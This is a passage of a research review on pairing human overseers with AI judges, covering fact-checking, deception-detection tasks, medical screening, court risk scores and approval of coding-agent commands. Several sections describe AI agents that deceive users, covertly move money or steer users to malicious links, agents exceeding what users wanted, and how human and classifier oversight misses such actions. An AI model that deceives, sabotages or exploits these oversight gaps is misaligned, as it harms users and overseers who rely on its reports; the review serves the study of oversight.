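On the low-confidence sentences, people were right about 30 more times than the AI. Routing therefore cut the total number of errors from about 236 to 205, a reduction of 13%, while using people's verdicts on only 15% of the sentences. Using their verdicts on every sentence would have raised the total to about 372. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the people's overall majority vote, which would make their disadvantage smaller.)

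### Evidence without a verdict

The AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences were less reliable than people's, but people might do even better if they saw some of its output, such as the web pages it had found. To test this, Jain and colleagues divided workers into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

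The table gives the accuracy of individual people, not majority votes. The 45% is inferred from the other published figures.

| Shown with the sentence | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | 45% |

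The quotations helped people when the AI had judged a sentence correctly and did no measurable harm when it had judged wrongly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but made people much worse at catching its errors. Si and colleagues found a similar trade-off with GPT-3.5 and Wikipedia passages.

The better display depends on how often the AI is right about the sentences people see. At the rates in the table, quotations alone give higher accuracy if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. The AI was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences but on 87.7% of the full set. Routing therefore changes which display works best, because it leaves people with the cases where the AI's conclusions are least reliable.

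The other displays did not significantly improve accuracy. People who saw search results without selected quotations were right 68.7% of the time, and those who saw opposing arguments were right 64.9% of the time. The arguments were twice as long as any other display, and the team had not trained the AI to argue both sides. Every display warned that the AI could be wrong. In another test, people who could earn a bonus for accuracy still followed the AI's wrong verdicts.

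The benefit of the quotations was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but it is less certain than the p-value suggests because the team compared each of nine displays with no help. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a result that strong about 19% of the time. Other experiments with sources had similar results, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

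The team then gave the quotations to 264 people to collect enough judgments for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and routing reached 91.3% accuracy on the full set, leaving about 167 errors, 29% fewer than the AI made alone.

### How much of the gain holds up?

Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on the same 1,918 sentences. This favours thresholds below which the AI happened to do badly or people happened to do well, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too large. Pairing also beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the existence of a gain does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

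The jump to 91.3% has another possible explanation. The 89.3% came from the first wave of raters, whereas everyone who had taken part in an earlier experiment could join the group that saw the quotations. Many may have become better fact-checkers through practice. A third wave, again drawn from the more experienced pool, helps separate practice from assistance:

| People who judged the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy of routing |
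|---|---|
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Later group, search results and quotations | 91.3% |
| Third wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Third wave, search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Third wave, full AI output including confidence | 88.9% |

Routing reached 90.3% with experienced raters who had no help, even though each majority vote in the third wave used about 3.6 judgments instead of 5.5. Giving them the quotations added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Practice could therefore explain much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

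By the third wave, seeing all of the AI's output (its reasoning, verdicts and confidence) lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so deferring to it reduced people's accuracy more as their own judgment improved. A display that a developer tests on new reviewers may not suit the same reviewers a few months later.

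The third wave also supports the main result, since routing still beat the AI by 2.6 points with new human judgments and the original 62% threshold. But the sentences and the AI's verdicts were the same, and some people may have seen a sentence before. The study shows that a person and an AI can achieve synergy on fact-checking, but not how large the gain would be on new sentences.

When people judged every sentence instead of leaving some to the AI, they made more errors than the AI alone, even with AI help. This was largely because the AI was so accurate on the sentences where its confidence was high.

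### A wider mix of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether routing would work beyond fact-checking. Their 1,586 items included expert science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, factual questions that require searching, and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. They set thresholds on 40% of the items and tested them on the other 952, so they did not choose thresholds using the test data.

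GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test items and the majority vote of people on 49.9%. Their answers overlapped as follows:

| Outcome | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 390 | 41.0% |
| Only GPT-5-mini right (risk) | 266 | 27.9% |
| Only people right (opportunity) | 85 | 8.9% |
| Both wrong | 211 | 22.2% |

The best routing rules reached 69.3% accuracy, about four more correct answers than GPT-5-mini gave alone. This difference could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues had chosen their sample size based on the larger gain in the fact-checking study, and afterwards estimated that they had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points. Oracle choice would have reached 77.8%.

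The rules sent people only 9 of the 85 items that people got right and GPT-5-mini got wrong. After calibration, GPT-5-mini's confidence averaged 65% on those 85 items and 52% on the items that both judges got wrong, so its lowest confidence tended to be on questions that were hard for both. Even the best confidence threshold for the test items, chosen with the answers known, would have reached only 69.5%.

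#### Looking for deception

The suspicious conversations, the closest of these tasks to AI oversight, made up 19% of the test items but 33% of the opportunity. In one set, Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor tries to get its user to do something unsafe. The cases that only people judged correctly involved social manipulation, such as steering the conversation towards a researcher's email address, while those that only GPT-5-mini judged correctly involved technical dangers, such as a suspicious link.

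Routing did not make use of this difference because GPT-5-mini's confidence did not indicate when it was wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence scores separated correct from incorrect answers about 50% of the time, no better than chance, so recalibrating them would not help.

Some of the opportunity for people to correct the AI was probably luck. In SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an agent may be secretly pursuing a harmful goal, people were right on 14 of the 27 transcripts that GPT-5-mini got wrong. Random guessing would get about as many right, since every answer was yes or no. People were right on only 42% of all the transcripts, so their disagreements with GPT-5-mini are weak evidence that they had noticed anything it missed.

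The scoring may also have penalised good judgment, because an agent counted as deceptive only if it completed its harmful task. One that tried and failed counted as innocent. Shi and colleagues, who also used SHADE-Arena, describe a transcript in which the AI judge correctly pointed out a data leak but its verdict counted as wrong under the answer key.

### Two answers, or one task in pieces

Xu and colleagues then tested two forms of assistance on items where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The test set contained 122 such items. With *top-two assistance*, people saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each, so they might recognise the right answer even if the model ranked the wrong one higher.

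Top-two assistance raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as GPT-5-mini's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct answers:

| | No help | Top-two assistance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini right (46 items) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5-mini wrong (76 items) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The increase in the second row could be due to chance. When GPT-5-mini was wrong, people adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. On some tasks they also seemed to favour the first answer on the list, even when the second was right.

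*Subtask delegation* divides the work more finely. GPT-5-mini splits a question into smaller ones, answers each, and asks a person about any it answered with less than 80% confidence. The person can also change the other answers. GPT-5-mini then combines the answers into a final one. On average, it produced about nine smaller questions per item and sent a fifth of them to people.

Delegation works best when a question consists of separate facts to look up. On 20 factual questions, delegation gave the right answer 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for GPT-5-mini. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence that the pairing does better than either alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, delegation was right only once, while people alone got half of them right. These questions required weighing several technical constraints together, and GPT-5-mini sometimes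 answered every part confidently but still reached the wrong conclusion.

Delegation also failed on all 17 deception items. In one, a tutor discussing gardening was trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided the conversation into ten subtasks about topics such as weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payments, answered them all confidently, and passed none to the person.

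Random guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no items right, so the score of zero suggests that the final answers no longer addressed the original question. When people split an oversight task into parts, at least one part still needs to be a check on whether the AI did something wrong.

### Safety tasks and top-three assistance

Shi and colleagues collected a larger set of items with more emphasis on safety. Some were about whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others were factual questions, reasoning puzzles and questions about bias.

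Conditions looked favourable for pairing. Across the 3,957 items, human committees were almost as accurate as Sonnet, and an oracle that always picked whichever of the two was right would have scored about 13 points more than Sonnet. On the items the team held out for testing, the error correlation between people and either model was about 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. An oracle choosing between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1% on those items, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini. A human committee was therefore potentially a more useful second judge alongside Sonnet than another capable AI.

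On the robot tasks whose instructions spelled out the objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. This was partly because people were more cautious. They also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 1 safe task that people accepted. But people still prevented many more errors than they introduced.

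#### How the ceiling fell

The team extended top-two assistance to three answers. They also hid Sonnet's confidence and put its answers in random order, so that people could not simply pick the first. The share of Sonnet's errors that people corrected still fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

The fall limits what any later rule for choosing between the two verdicts can achieve. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, so the opportunity is 34.7% multiplied by the correction rate. Adding the opportunity to Sonnet's own accuracy gives the score for oracle choice:

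| | No help | Top-three assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's accuracy | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Correction rate | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Opportunity | 34.7% × 0.367 = 12.7% | 34.7% × 0.206 = 7.1% |
| Oracle choice | 78.0% | 72.4% |

Assistance reduced the possible gain over Sonnet by more than 40%. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because they agreed with Sonnet more often both when it was wrong and when it was right. This resembles the copying model, except that people did not become more accurate overall.

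When the right answer was on the list but Sonnet ranked another first, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so the explanations probably revealed which answer it ranked first.

In one example, a trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and mentioned the tip in its report to a manager. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted people agreed. Sonnet gave an argument for each side, and its argument for deception was that the agent was trying to "obscure the true basis for the trade". All three people who saw the arguments called the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unassisted group.

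Top-three assistance reduced committee accuracy most on factual questions that required web searches, by 26.3 points. The version of Sonnet that suggested answers had no search tool, while the version used as the AI judge could search on these questions and on another set about cultural knowledge. These two sets contain more than a quarter of the AI judge's errors, so this difference in search access may explain part of the overall fall in the correction rate.

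#### Delegation revised

Shi and colleagues also changed subtask delegation so that Gemini had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask contributed to it. The complete failure on deception did not recur. On the held-out SHADE-Arena transcripts, people scored 71.7% with delegation and 61.0% without help, but Gemini alone also scored 71.7%.

Across all the datasets, delegation raised committee accuracy to 64.5%, but the correction rate on Gemini's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. By the same calculation as for Sonnet, oracle choice fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%. One reason may be that people had little left to do. On the cultural knowledge questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mainly reviewed its answers.

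#### Were the groups comparable?

The available records do not show that the team randomly assigned people to the different kinds of help, so the assisted groups may have differed from the unassisted ones in skill or effort. Some groups were also small. Eleven people made all the unassisted judgments on the 640 robot tasks, about 175 each, so one unusually careful or careless person could noticeably change the results.

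The team caught two errors that would have distorted the comparison. In one dataset, older records had given the unassisted committees more votes per question. In another, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08% of answers from people using delegation. This difference accounted for most of delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset. Such mistakes are easy to make when each kind of help has its own screen, and they can change the results by more than the effects under study.

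### Routing on the safety tasks

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method, AI model and type of assistance. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better single judge.

That average gives each combination the same weight and compares routing with whichever judge turned out to be better on that dataset, which a developer would not know in advance. When the 3,163 test items are pooled instead, routing gave a small gain. Sonnet alone was right on 67.0% and unassisted committees on 64.6%. A rule that followed whichever side was more consistent, Sonnet across its five answers or the three people on the committee, was right on 67.9%. The gain of 0.9 points over Sonnet was statistically significant, but it was less than a tenth of what oracle choice would have added.

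The largest gain was on the factual questions that required searching, where Sonnet was right on 81.2%, people on 80.4%, and the best routing rule on 86.2%. Together with the fact-checking results, this suggests that routing works best when people can look up the answer. On similar questions, Xu and colleagues found a rise from 86.7% to 88.3%, one of their larger gains.

The results on the safety tasks were much less encouraging. On the robot tasks and the two deception sets, routing by consistency and routing by a question's content both missed the same corrections, about 59% of those available from humans, compared with 3% to 4% on the other five datasets. On 39 unsafe robot tasks, for example, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while all three people gave the right one. Because both sides were unanimous, the rule treated these cases as ties and chose Sonnet's answer.

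Routing by content was based on patterns from the earlier study. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, assigned each question using written rules, such as sending social manipulation to people and technical sabotage to the AI. On average, this scored about one point lower than using the AI alone, a difference that could be chance. The earlier patterns came from small numbers of disagreements and did not carry over to the new tasks well enough to be useful.

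Routing removed most of the benefit of top-three assistance on items that Sonnet got right, because the routing rule already used the AI's answer on 60% to 70% of all items. On items that Sonnet got wrong, routing with assisted people was still 7.2 points less accurate than routing with unassisted people. Assistance that looks helpful when people judge every case can therefore be harmful with routing.

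### Why the results differ

The gap in accuracy explains much of the difference between the first two studies. Each team identified a similar share of items on which the AI had low confidence, 15% in the fact-checking study and 13% in the second. The published figures give the AI's lead over the majority vote of people on these items and on the rest:

| AI judge's lead over people | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
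|---|---|---|
| Other items | 10 points | 21 points |
| Low-confidence items | −11 points | 2 points |

Low confidence shifted the balance towards people by about 20 points in both studies. That was enough to put people ahead in the first, but GPT-5-mini had started too far in front in the second. (The comparison is rough, because Xu and colleagues picked the least confident items within each dataset instead of using one threshold for all of them.)

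The accuracy gap can't explain the small gain in the third study, where people were almost as accurate as Sonnet. The main obstacle there was identifying when people were more likely than Sonnet to be right. Sonnet's stated confidence was only moderately good overall at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and doubt on Sonnet's part didn't always mean that people did better. When Sonnet's five answers to a question were divided, the better judge depended on the task. People won 33 disagreements and Sonnet won 17 on questions about cultural knowledge, while Sonnet won 17 and people won 11 on reasoning puzzles.

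Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by studying one task with an AI trained for it. Low confidence meant much the same thing across cases: the AI had difficulty settling a factual claim, which people could often settle through their own research. A developer who mixes several tasks may need a separate rule for each, and enough past cases with known answers to fit each rule.

Access to search also affects who is the better judge. On the search questions in the third study, a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, was right 7.9% of the time, compared with 80.4% for people. The instructions for the robot tasks prohibited outside help, but most of the other instructions did not specify whether people could search the web. Xu and colleagues let people use the internet and other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone. Some of the "unassisted" answers in that study may have had help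 from a chatbot, which could have made people's errors more like GPT-5-mini's.

Search is less useful for deciding whether an assistant is deceiving someone or a robot's task is dangerous. Instead of quoting a web page, a display for these tasks could highlight a passage from a transcript or list an agent's actions beside its instructions. None of the three teams tested showing people such evidence without the AI's verdict on these tasks, so it is unknown whether the display that worked best for fact-checking would help people catch unsafe behaviour.

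## What has pairing done in hospitals, courts and software work?

Those three studies used online workers judging test items. Radiologists, judges and programmers have also used AI in their own work, where mistakes can mean a missed cancer or an unnecessary stay in jail. The clearest gain comes from breast screening, where an AI's score determined how many radiologists read each scan. Simply showing an AI's estimate to a radiologist or a judge has helped much less.

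### Breast screening in Sweden

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could identify the scans that need a second reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial system that scores each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Transpara also helped radiologists look for cancers within each scan.

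The detection rates below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper. The other figures come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
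| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women for further tests when they used AI and 2.0% when they didn't.

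The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. That implies about 1.12 readings per scan instead of 2, so roughly 12% of scans had a second reader. Those scans probably contained most of the cancers. In Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in the trial gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found.

Better targeting explains how the programme could safely drop so many second readings, but not why it found more cancers. Radiologists may have read high-scoring scans more carefully, or Transpara may have drawn their attention to spots they would have overlooked. The trial can't separate these effects because the same women received both the triage and the help with detection.

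Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some grow too slowly to cause harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening does not find but doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as they had set out to do, but did not establish a decrease.

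The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but about two-thirds of it comes from finding extra cancers, whether or not they would have appeared before the next screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, it would have risen to about 78% even if the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000. The expert panel regards most of the extra cancers as worth finding, because they were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Women screened with AI also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), though this comparison was only descriptive.

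MASAI compared the pair with a demanding human baseline, since one radiologist with AI usually replaced two without it. But no group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial can show augmentation but not synergy. The simplest AI-only rule, recalling every woman with a score of 10, would have recalled roughly 12% of women instead of about 2%. A stricter cutoff would recall fewer women but miss more cancers, and the trial provides no direct evidence of how it would compare with the pair.

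In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading.

### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

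*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI only gave advice. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that estimates the probability of each of several abnormalities. The radiologists saw some X-rays with CheXpert's estimates, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither.

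Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study. When the radiologists saw CheXpert's estimates, theirs moved 18% closer to them, but their average error did not fall. Clinical history, which CheXpert was not given, reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

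The radiologists' unaided estimates contained useful information that CheXpert's lacked. A statistical combination of the two ranked a patient with an abnormality above one without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for CheXpert alone.

The radiologists' average performance stayed flat because CheXpert's estimates helped when they confidently ruled out an abnormality and did harm when they were uncertain. Extra information can't, on average, harm someone who combines it correctly with what they already know, so the radiologists must have been using the estimates incorrectly.

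#### Two mistakes that interact

Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model similar to the formula for sensible and excessive deference given earlier:

final odds = (evidence from the AI)^*b* × (radiologist's own odds)^*d*

A radiologist who combined the two correctly would have *b* and *d* both equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

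Underweighting alone would waste some of the AI's value but would not make radiologists less accurate. If *d* is 1, someone who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still gets closer to it. The harm arose because the radiologists also treated CheXpert's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on an X-ray puts the probability at 50%. On X-rays with such a shadow, the AI usually reports about 60% if the abnormality is present and 30% if it is not. This time it reports 30%, so the radiologist should lower their estimate.

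But 30% is also well above the 10% base rate. A radiologist who forgets that the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow will treat it as new evidence of an abnormality, with odds of 3.9 to 1. With *b* at 0.26, those odds shrink to 1.4 to 1, which raises the radiologist's estimate from 50% to 59%. Full weight would have raised it to 79%, so underweighting the AI limits the damage here.

In the experiment, when CheXpert's estimate was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the radiologists' average estimate, but combining the information correctly would have lowered it. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire unless they also learned to allow for the overlap.

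The cause may differ in other work. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) reports Moehring's account of a related experiment in which fact-checkers did worse than a very confident AI would have done alone. Their main mistake was overrating their own information. Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities better, or training AI systems to focus on information people are not already using.

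#### One or the other

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate who should decide each case: the radiologist alone, the AI (CheXpert) alone, or the radiologist with the AI's estimate. The answer depends on the AI's estimate and on the cost of the radiologist's time. Radiologists spent an average of 2.8 minutes per patient. For most cases, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone.

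When the AI is reliable, a radiologist who gives too little weight to its estimate adds cost and sometimes error. When the AI is uncertain, its estimate tends to mislead the radiologist, who does better without seeing it. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own information, AI assistance would be the best choice for many more patients.

The recommendation uses the measured results directly, so it doesn't depend on the fitted model being right. But it was calculated from an experiment, and the researchers did not test it in a clinic. It also applies to the average radiologist, while 48% of the radiologists in the experiment improved with the AI's help.

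### Learning which scans to hand over

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues developed CoDoC, a rule for deciding whether to accept an existing AI system's diagnosis or defer to clinicians. CoDoC never examines the images. For each past case, it learns from the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' verdict, and whether the patient had the disease. From these it estimates at which scores the AI has been more accurate than clinicians. It accepts the AI's verdict on new patients with those scores and defers to clinicians on the rest.

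CoDoC was more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone in tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis screening, which is evidence of synergy that MASAI did not provide. On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

The CoDoC study is also weaker evidence because the researchers replayed stored records. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. No trial published since appears to have let CoDoC decide who reads new patients' scans. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for grading liver scarring that also divides cases between a model and radiologists. It reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%, but also on test sets.

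CoDoC's results could differ in a live trial. The clinicians in the stored records had read every scan, most of which showed no disease. With CoDoC, they would read only the scans it deferred to them, knowing that the AI's reading was not considered reliable enough to use. That might make them more careful, or too quick to suspect disease.

The rule can also go out of date when the AI changes. On the Norwegian data, a newer version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. The same score means something slightly different in each version, so a developer would need to relearn the cutoffs after an update like this.

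### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a written promise or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a simple formula that uses age and criminal history to score how likely someone is to miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns these scores into a recommendation. In a randomised trial, the judge saw the PSA's output in only some cases.

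In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen the recommendation and in 24% when the judge had. In most disagreements, the PSA recommended bail and the judge chose release.

#### Outcomes that nobody sees

These decisions are hard to check because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. If they scored only the people released without bail, they would miss every unnecessary demand for it.

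Randomisation offers a way round this. Suppose the two groups have 1,000 cases each, with these invented results:

| | Judge without PSA | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then misconduct | 150 | 155 |
| Released, no misconduct | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 235 |

Random assignment means each group should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Nobody knows that number, but with the PSA the judge released 10 more such people, so 10 fewer must have faced unnecessary bail. The judge also released 5 more people who went on to misbehave. The PSA therefore reduced errors by 10 − 5 = 5 per 1,000, although the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

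In the real data, the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three kinds of misconduct. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It did find hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

#### The score without the judge

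The PSA never decided a case alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate the best and worst results it might have had if it did. The main uncertainty is how people would have behaved if the PSA recommended their release but the judge required bail, which happened in less than a tenth of cases. Assuming that all or none of them would have behaved well gives the best and worst results.

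Within those limits, following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. When the researchers counted only new violent crime as misconduct, the PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. This is unsurprising because the PSA recommended bail in about 36% of cases, while new violent crime occurred in only 5%.

Whether the judge did better than the PSA alone depends on how much each error matters. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better if an unnecessary demand for bail counts as at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by such a crime. Below that weight, the data were inconclusive. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

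They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model that newer models have long surpassed. Like the PSA, it was harsher than the judge and made more errors. The judge may have benefited from knowing case details that neither system received.

These are interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the trial's cases. The analysis also counts bail as correct whenever the person would have misbehaved if released, whether or not bail would have prevented it. In a wider review, *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges often override the scores, and there is little evidence on when this helps.

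One reason to expect little from pretrial scores is their limited accuracy. According to studies in the review, the tools rank a person who goes on to misbehave above one who doesn't only 64% to 73% of the time. The human was the better judge in this setting, and the advice could add little.

### Approving what a software agent does

Many coding agents ask for permission before running commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

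Such a high rate suggests people are clicking without reading, but it doesn't prove they miss anything. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 20 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those 20 and approve 99.8%. A careless reviewer who rejected 3% at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would catch fewer than one of the 20 on average.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because it contains an error.

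Hospital data have the same problem. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but most reading errors would not show up in death rates.

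#### Planting dangerous commands

To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was studying. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They also gave the same commands to *auto mode*, which uses an AI classifier to approve or block an agent's actions. The published counts fill in the four outcomes:

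| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier missed, the testers caught only 6, or 5%. Blocking a command whenever either objected would therefore have stopped 943 dangerous commands, 6 more than the classifier stopped alone.

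The error correlation in this table is only about 0.09, but the low overlap barely helps because the testers caught so few of the dangerous commands.

Fatigue probably contributed. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers may also have been less careful than programmers protecting their own files. The planted commands were all dangerous, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. In a separate test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%.

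That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It often detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Human review seems more likely to help with these errors, because users know what they meant to authorise. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

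Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

### What the gains have in common

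In the arrangements that reduced errors, the AI's score helped decide which cases received human attention. MASAI assigned second readers to the scans most likely to show cancer, CoDoC sent clinicians the cases where their record was better than the AI's, and ScreenTrustCAD sent extra scans to a consensus meeting. In the chest X-ray experiment and the Wisconsin court, a person received every case and had to judge how much to rely on the AI's output. The two kinds of arrangement overlap, since MASAI's radiologists also had the AI's help while reading.

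Both partners also need something to contribute. In Wisconsin the score added too little to the judge's decisions, so a developer would need to provide better advice. In the permission test the people added too little to the classifier's decisions, so a developer would need to send users fewer requests and choose ones where the user knows something the classifier does not.

Good rules for dividing the work also require many past cases with known outcomes. Breast screening programmes have them because they read huge numbers of scans and many missed cancers come to light within two years. Courts never learn what the people they detained would have done if released. Dangerous actions by software agents are so rare that Anthropic had only 52 real examples for its test, too few to learn which kinds of action people judge better than the classifier does.

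## What changes when the AI under review grows stronger or is trained to pass?

Developers replace AI models every few months, so measurements of how well a person and an AI work together soon go out of date. A stronger AI leaves fewer errors for an overseer to correct. If developers train a model to win reviewers' approval, the errors that remain may be the ones those reviewers tend to miss.

### When the AI judge is right 98% of the time

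Suppose an AI judge is right on 980 of 1,000 cases. An overseer who judges the same cases separately is right on 6 of the AI's 20 errors (30%) and wrong on 98 of its 980 correct answers (10%). The 6 opportunity cases make up 0.6% of the total, and the 98 risk cases make up 9.8%.

The overseer and the AI judge disagree on 104 cases, and the AI judge is right on 98 of them (94%). To break even, a rule for settling disagreements must be about 16 times as likely to favor the overseer when the AI is wrong as when it is right (98 / 6 ≈ 16.3). A third reviewer who settled 90% of disagreements correctly, whichever side was right, would fix 5.4 errors and introduce 9.8.

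The table shows how the hurdle rises if the overseer's two rates stay the same while the AI improves:

| AI judge's accuracy | Opportunity | Risk | Risk divided by opportunity | Largest possible cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4.5 points | 8.5 points | 1.9 | 30% |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 9.5 points | 6.3 | 30% |
| 98% | 0.6 points | 9.8 points | 16.3 | 30% |
| 99.5% | 0.15 points | 9.95 points | 66 | 30% |

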